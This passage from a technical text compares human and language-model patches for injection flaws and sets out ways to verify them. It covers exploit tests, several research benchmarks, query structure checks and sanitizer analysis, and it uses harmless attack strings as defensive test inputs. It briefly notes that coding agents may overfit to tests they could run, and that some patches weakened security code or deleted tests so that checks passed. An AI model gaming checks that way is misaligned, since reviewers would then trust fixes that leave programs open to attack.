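The available figures don't show whether people write inadequate sanitizers more or less often than language models do, because they come from separate groups of alerts and use different standards. A fair comparison would give people and models the same injection alerts and then attack the patched programs.

The PredicateFix study provides the closest comparison between developers and models. One in ten of the developers' changes had cleared the alert by accident, and about 15 percent of the models' patches that cleared the alert were wrong. These rates measure different things, since a change that cleared an alert by accident may still have removed the flaw, while the models' patches were inspected for damage to the program.

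Snyk's training data supports the more limited conclusion that people write silencing patches often enough that Berabi and colleagues had human reviewers screen the changes.

The formula for P(fixed given clear) also applies to people. A developer who edits and rescans code until the alert is gone is running the same loop as an automated system, with different values for *c*, *a* and *s*, though none of these studies measured those values for people. In the five Coverity projects, the median time before developers fixed an alert ranged from 36 to 245 days, most of which they presumably spent on other work. GitHub's agent delivers a patch within minutes, so even if its patches are no worse than a developer's, a team can accumulate unverified ones much faster.

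Many patches are no longer clearly the work of either a person or a model. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, participants with SECGen's report saw GPT-4o's patch while writing their own. One of them said of such suggestions, "I would not blindly apply them myself." The study doesn't report how many participants changed the suggested patch before submitting it.

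## Checks that show whether an injection fix works

The most direct way to check an injection fix is to attack the program before and after the change. An exploit test automates this by sending an attack and checking for its effect, such as a shop page that lists every item instead of one. The attack must succeed on the old version and fail on the new one.

A project's ordinary tests can't replace an exploit test. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a version of Google's Gemini Flash write 319 patches for 64 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, then ran the project's tests and an exploit test on each patch. Of the 112 patches that passed the project's tests, 33 (29 percent) left the program open to attack. Only about one in six cross-site scripting patches worked. The model saw just the code and the name of the weakness and had no tools. A current coding agent would probably write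 better patches, though the project's tests would be no better at catching the bad ones.

### Choosing the attack

Running the attack on the old version shows whether the attack suits the sink context. Suppose a developer tests patch A with `7' OR '1'='1`, a well-known attack on quoted strings. The attack fails, so the patch seems to work. But it would have failed on the original handler too, because the shop's query has no quotation marks around the id and the extra ones only cause a syntax error. `0 OR 1=1` would have succeeded on both versions, showing that the patch had not removed the vulnerability.

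Even a suitable attack tests only one input. Suppose another developer makes the handler reject any id that contains the word `OR`. The attack with `0 OR 1=1` now fails, and item 7 still loads. But a visitor who sends `id` as the value still gets every name, as in the Perl example. This patch is overfitted, meaning that it blocks the tested attack but leaves the vulnerability in place.

A better input for a bare number is `8-1`. If the database evaluates it as part of the query, the page shows item 7. If the program treats it as one value, MySQL uses the 8 at the start and the page shows item 8. The table lists similar inputs for other positions discussed earlier.

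| Where the value lands | Test input | Result if the fix works |
|---|---|---|
| bare number in a query | `8-1` | item 8 or an error, not item 7 |
| string in single quotation marks | `O'Brien`, `lamp\` | a search for exactly that name |
| column name after `ORDER BY` | `price, name` | an error or the default order |
| address of a link | `javascript:alert(1)` | no working link to that address |
| search term for `grep` | `--version` | a search for that text |

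These inputs are harmless, so a team can keep them in its test suite. The choice of inputs is based on how each parser works, not on a study that compared test inputs. A patch could still handle any one of them without removing the vulnerability, for instance by rejecting every id with a hyphen, so it is best to use several.

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well exploit tests identify correct patches. Its benchmark contains 100 known vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. Each vulnerability comes with the security test that the project's developers added with their fix, and with the project's other tests. The researchers confirmed by hand that each security test checks for the reported flaw and not just for a new feature, for example by requiring the program to reject malicious input. They also required each security test to fail on the vulnerable version and pass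 on the fixed one.

They then ran six repair systems, three of which were coding agents, and counted how many patches passed each check:

| Check | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| The patch stopped the exploit | 119 |
| The project's other tests also passed | 104 |
| Reviewers also judged the patch equivalent to the developers' fix | 98 |

Fourteen of the 15 patches that broke other tests came from the agents, which tended to make larger edits. Some of these patches may have been sound, since a brittle test can fail after a harmless change. The last six patches eliminated were overfitted, because they left out conditions that the developers' fix handles but the tests don't cover.

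Reviewers judged 94 percent of the patches that passed both kinds of test to be correct. Passing both is much better evidence that a fix works than a vanished alert, though the 94 percent figure may not apply to injection fixes. Only six of the 100 vulnerabilities involve cross-site scripting, and SQL injection isn't among the benchmark's most common categories. The agents could also run the tests later used to evaluate their patches, so they could have overfit to them. And because the reviewers used the developers' fix as the standard, they would have accepted a patch with the same gap as that fix.

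### Attacking the patched program again

A tester can check a patch for overfitting by writing new attacks after the patch exists. SlicePatch, a repair system for PHP web applications, generates these attacks automatically by varying the original one. The test set in Wang and Meng's *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* consists of 96 known vulnerabilities in 12 applications: 67 SQL injection, 22 cross-site scripting and seven command injection.

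SlicePatch first replays the original exploit. If the exploit no longer works, the system runs the old and patched applications side by side for an hour and sends the same requests to both. It generates these requests from the exploit and from values that appear in the changed code. A patch has to meet three conditions:

1. No variant of the attack succeeds against the patched application.
2. PHP reports no syntax errors or fatal errors caused by the patch.
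3. Both applications give the same response to harmless requests, apart from details such as timestamps.

The third condition makes the old version a substitute for a test suite, which many PHP applications lack.

With seven language models, the system rejected 7,002 patches. Replaying the exploit was enough to reject 4,502 of them. The other 2,500 had stopped the exploit but failed the side-by-side comparison:

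| Problem found | Patches |
|---|---|
| A variant of the attack succeeded | 592 |
| The patch caused a PHP error | 862 |
| A harmless request got a different response | 1,046 |

The 862 patches with PHP errors show how easily a replay can mislead. If the page no longer runs, the attack fails too.

SlicePatch repaired 566 vulnerabilities in total across the seven models. Counting those repairs, roughly one in five patches that stopped the original exploit were still open to a variant. The system made many attempts at the hardest vulnerabilities, and each attempt counts separately, so this rate isn't typical of finished patches. But most of the test set is SQL injection, so the result is good evidence that replaying one attack is too weak a check for injection fixes.

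The comparison wrongly rejected sound patches for two vulnerabilities because the test requests had changed permissions or database settings, which made the two copies respond differently. It also wrongly accepted a patch that contained a syntax error and broke the login for Piwigo, a photo gallery. The testing software tried to log in for the whole hour, so no attack succeeded and the system recorded the patch as successful. Wang and Meng have since changed the software to treat repeated login failures as a failed validation.

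In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) used an agent to look for new attacks on patched programs. One agent writes a working exploit, and another edits the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then studies the patched program and tries to break it again. All later versions of the patch must block every new exploit that works. The process repeats for up to four rounds. The software prevents the patching agent from editing the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

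The test of the system covered 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent found another exploit after the patch had blocked the first. Some of these may have been the same attack in a different encoding, since the software confirmed only that each exploit worked and wasn't an exact repeat. In four runs, the agent was still finding new exploits in the last round.

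The researchers judged the final patches with exploits they had written themselves, which the agents never saw. They compared P2Patch with a single repair attempt by the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Exploits used for judging | Blocked after a single attempt | Blocked with P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the developers' official fix stops | 78% | 85% |
| Those that still work after the official fix | 42% | 63% |

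The improvement raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09, which is a small price for a serious flaw.

The second row of the table is possible only because official fixes are often incomplete. Iranmanesh and colleagues could still exploit 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities after the developers' fix. One example is plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path begins with the target directory's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an archive could still write to a neighboring directory. The developers corrected the comparison in 2025. The flaw is path traversal, not injection, but an exploit test based on the original report would have passed for all nine years.

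This also helps explain why Iranmanesh and colleagues found problems in 41 percent of runs, while Bui and colleagues rejected only 6 percent of patches in their final review. Reviewers who compare a patch with the developers' fix find only the problems the developers thought of, whereas an attacker can find gaps in both. The two studies also used different programs and repair systems, so neither percentage is an estimate for injection fixes in general.

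If the attacking agent finds nothing, that is useful evidence that the patch works. But it comes from one agent's search within a limited budget, and another attacker might still succeed.

### Attacks that never ran

The Piwigo patch passed because the software counted an attack as failed when it had never reached its target. P2Patch avoids this mistake by recording each run as one of three outcomes: the exploit worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test files count as inconclusive, and a patch gets no credit for them.

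FALCON, the system whose attack feedback improved generated code in the experiments described earlier, makes a similar distinction. Le and colleagues designed it so that the model writing the attacks doesn't also decide whether they succeeded:

1. A language model writes probes, short scripts that call the changed code with hostile input. A probe contains no expected result and no verdict.
2. The system discards probes that replace the function they are supposed to test, or that perform the dangerous operation themselves.
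3. It runs the remaining probes in an isolated environment and records what the program did, including any commands it tried to run.
4. A verifier judges these records. It applies fixed rules first, and a language model decides the unclear cases without seeing the program's code.

The separation simplifies both tasks. A model that writes a complete security test has to predict the correct result, and a model that judges source code has to work out every way the program might run. A model that judges a record only has to assess what already happened. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 judged 88 percent of the records correctly but only 61 percent of the programs.

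The second step is necessary because a probe can produce a false result. For example, if a probe opens a secret file and prints the contents, safe code may appear to have leaked them. When Le and colleagues ran FALCON on larger Python projects, these checks discarded 11 percent of 24,515 probes.

FALCON calls a program insecure if any valid probe shows a violation, and secure if at least one valid probe ran and none showed a violation. If no valid probe ran, the result is "no-evidence". Without this third result, FALCON could call a program secure because every probe was invalid.

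A "secure" label is still weak evidence if it requires only one valid probe. With GPT-5.4 writing the attacks, FALCON found violations in 20 percent of programming tasks with one probe and 40 percent with ten to 20. A test report should therefore state how many valid attacks ran.

When Le and colleagues used FALCON to train models, they gave programs the full security reward even without evidence, to avoid penalizing correct code. A team deciding whether to accept a patch that lacks such evidence has more reason to treat it as untested.

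### Checking the structure of the finished query

An exploit test detects an attack by its effect. A structure check examines the query itself and determines whether the visitor's input stayed inside one literal, so it can reveal a flaw even when the page looks normal. It applies the adequacy definition to one request at a time:

1. Send a test input and record the exact query that the program sends to the database.
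2. Parse the query with the database's own grammar.
3. Find the text that came from the input, after any escaping.
4. Confirm that this text is the whole content of one number or one string.

For the input `8-1`, patch A produces the condition on the first line below. The second line shows the condition if the patch also had quotation marks:

```text
id = 8-1        a subtraction with two numbers
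id = '8-1'      one string
```

Patch A fails, and the version with quotation marks passes. Testing Patch B doesn't require a parser. The tester compares the statements recorded for two different inputs. Both are `SELECT name FROM items WHERE id = ?`, so the visitor's data isn't in the text that the database parses as SQL.

Su and Wassermann's SQLCHECK automates the parsing steps, but they tested it as a filter for live requests, not as a check on patches. FALCON uses a simpler rule, reporting SQL injection if the probe's text appears directly in the query and no bound parameter contains it. This rule would catch patch A but, taken literally, would also flag `'8-1'`, where the text is safely inside a string. Parsing the query would avoid that false alarm.

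For a shell command, the tester can record the arguments that the called program receives. This could have exposed the flaw in PHPMailer's first patch without an attack, because the two escaping functions together would have changed the ordinary address `o'brien@example.com` to `o\brien@example.com'`.

A structure check covers only the inputs that the tester tries, and only one parser. For example, a search for `--version` passes a check that uses the shell's parser, although `grep` treats it as an option. The test parser must also use the same encoding as the real one, for the same reason that the escaping function on the shop's Japanese page must. The case for using structure checks on patches comes from reasoning about parsers, not from an experiment that measured how many bad fixes the checks catch.

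### Checking the sanitizer for every input

If a patch contains a sanitizer of its own, a few test inputs may miss the one that defeats it. The two phases of *Saner* cover more. The first overestimates the set of strings that could reach the sink, so if none of them is dangerous, the sanitization is correct for the PHP features that the tool supports. (It doesn't support `eval`, which runs text as code, or some uses of arrays.)

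If the estimate contains a dangerous string, the program may still never produce it. The dynamic phase therefore works backward from the sink to extract the sanitizing code, then runs that code on attack strings that hide dangerous characters in many ways. If one gets through, the developer has a concrete example of the flaw.

If no attack gets through, Balzarotti and colleagues let the tool either treat the case as a false alarm, which saves work but may hide a real flaw, or pass it to a programmer. The result depends on the collection of attacks, which would need to include one without quotation marks to expose patch A.

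Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues (2011), in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, replaced the collection of test inputs with a mathematical analysis of the function. BEK is a small programming language for functions that transform text. It is limited enough that software can translate each function into a finite transducer, a machine that reads one character at a time and writes output according to a fixed set of rules. The shop's `clean` function, for example, needs only three:

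```text
read '                 write \'
read \                 write \\
read anything else     write it unchanged
```

Because the rules are finite, an algorithm can answer certain questions about inputs of any length, which can include whether the sanitizer is adequate. The sanitizer is adequate for a particular sink context if every output it can produce remains a single literal there.

For a string in single quotation marks under MySQL's default settings, *D* contains every text with an unescaped apostrophe or an unfinished escape at the end. The three rules can't produce such a text, so `clean` is adequate for these strings. For the shop's bare id, *D* contains every text that isn't a plain number, and `clean` fails because it returns `0 OR 1=1` unchanged. If simple patterns can describe *D*, as they can in both cases, the algorithm can always determine whether the function is adequate.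 But a person has to choose the right *D*, and a proof that `clean` is adequate for quoted strings doesn't show that it is adequate for numbers.

Hooimeijer and colleagues used a narrower version of this test, which determines whether any input can make a sanitizer output a known attack string. Checking an HTML-escaping function against a public list of attacks took under 39 seconds. BEK can also compare two sanitizers and give an input on which they differ. In less than a second, it found that the HTML escaper in Microsoft's .NET framework left apostrophes unescaped, while the one in Microsoft's AntiXSS library escaped them. The researchers also hired freelance developers to write the same HTML-escaping function and found that most of the versions disagreed on some inputs.

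BEK can also check the combined effect of several sanitizers, which was the problem with PHPMailer's first patch. Only 29 percent of the sanitizers tested gave the same result in either order, and about 79 percent gave the same result whether applied once or twice.

The main drawback is that someone has to rewrite the function in BEK before the analysis can start. The software can translate the BEK code back into JavaScript or C#, so a team can use the analyzed version in its program. The proof still covers only the function, not the quotation marks or encoding in the surrounding program.

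CodeQL's checks for incomplete escaping and missing anchors take much less work, since they run during a scan and flag specific lines for review. They detect only familiar mistakes, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the sanitizer is correct.

### Reading the change

One useful check is whether the patch removes the string-building or adds a sanitizer to it. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at the password-manager company 1Password analyzed 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent vulnerabilities. Twenty-six percent fixed the flaw without causing other problems, and another 20 percent fixed it but changed unrelated behavior. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place.

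One of the vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a Java framework that passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often escaped selected characters in the input, but a correct fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. 1Password warns that an attacker may be able to use different input to reach the dangerous operation left in the code. The percentages come from vulnerabilities chosen for their complex fixes, and some prompts contained wrong information, so the models would probably do better on the shop's query.

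A patch that adds a sanitizer can be correct, but its correctness depends on details that a later edit can change, such as the quotation marks in the query. It therefore needs more testing than a patch that binds the value to a placeholder.

The reviewer should also look for edits to sanitizer annotations, suppression comments, scanner settings and tests, because any of these can make a check pass without fixing the program. Iranmanesh and colleagues had two people review every patch that passed the automated checks, using criteria that included weakened security code, changes to the build system and deleted tests. The reviewers rejected 26 of the patches from GPT-5.6-luna, one of the four models tested. The paper doesn't break down the reasons, but 26 rejections are enough to justify the review.

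Finally, the reviewer can check whether a recognized sanitizer made the alert disappear by turning off the barrier and scanning again. Some analyzers don't let users turn off a built-in barrier, but deleting the sanitizer call in a temporary copy of the program has nearly the same effect. If the alert returns, the analyzer had stopped tracking the data at that call. The patch may still be correct, but the clean scan depended on the analyzer treating the function as a sanitizer. If the alert doesn't return, either another part of the patch broke the path or the analyzer lost track of the data. These conclusions follow from the reachability condition, and no experiment has shown how much time the extra scan saves reviewers.

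### A procedure for patches A and B

The checks can be combined in the following order, starting with those that need the least work. This order is based on judgment and has not been tested.

1. Read the whole change and look for edits to annotations, scanner settings and tests.
2. Find the sink and determine the sink context. Note whether the program still builds the query from the input.
3. If the patch adds a sanitizer call, delete the call in a temporary copy and scan again.
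4. Run exploit tests on the old and new versions, with several inputs chosen for the sink context. Count a test only if the attack worked on the old version and reached the sink's code on the new one.
5. Record the finished query and confirm that the input stays inside one literal, or that the text is the same for every input.
6. If the patch contains a handwritten sanitizer, test or analyze that function separately.
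7. Run the project's ordinary tests, and try legitimate values with unusual characters.

The next table applies the procedure to the two patches from the opening example, assuming an analyzer that recognizes the escaping function but ignores the sink context.

| Step | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other edits | none | none |
| 2. Query | still built from the input, which lands as a bare number | constant text with a placeholder |
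| 3. Scan without the sanitizer call | alert returns | no sanitizer call to delete |
| 4. Input `8-1` | item 7, as before the patch | item 8 |
| 4. Input `0 OR 1=1` | every name, as before the patch | item 0, if there is one |
| 5. Finished query | input becomes part of the condition | same text for every input |
| 6. Handwritten sanitizer | none | none |
| 7. Item 7 | correct page | correct page |

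Patch A fails at step 4, so a reviewer could reject it there. Patch B passes every step that applies to it.

If the developer of patch A adds quotation marks around the value, the new version passes steps 4 and 5, although the alert still returns in step 3. A reviewer could reasonably accept this version. The team should keep the `8-1` test in the project, because a later edit that drops the quotation marks would restore the vulnerability without restoring the alert.
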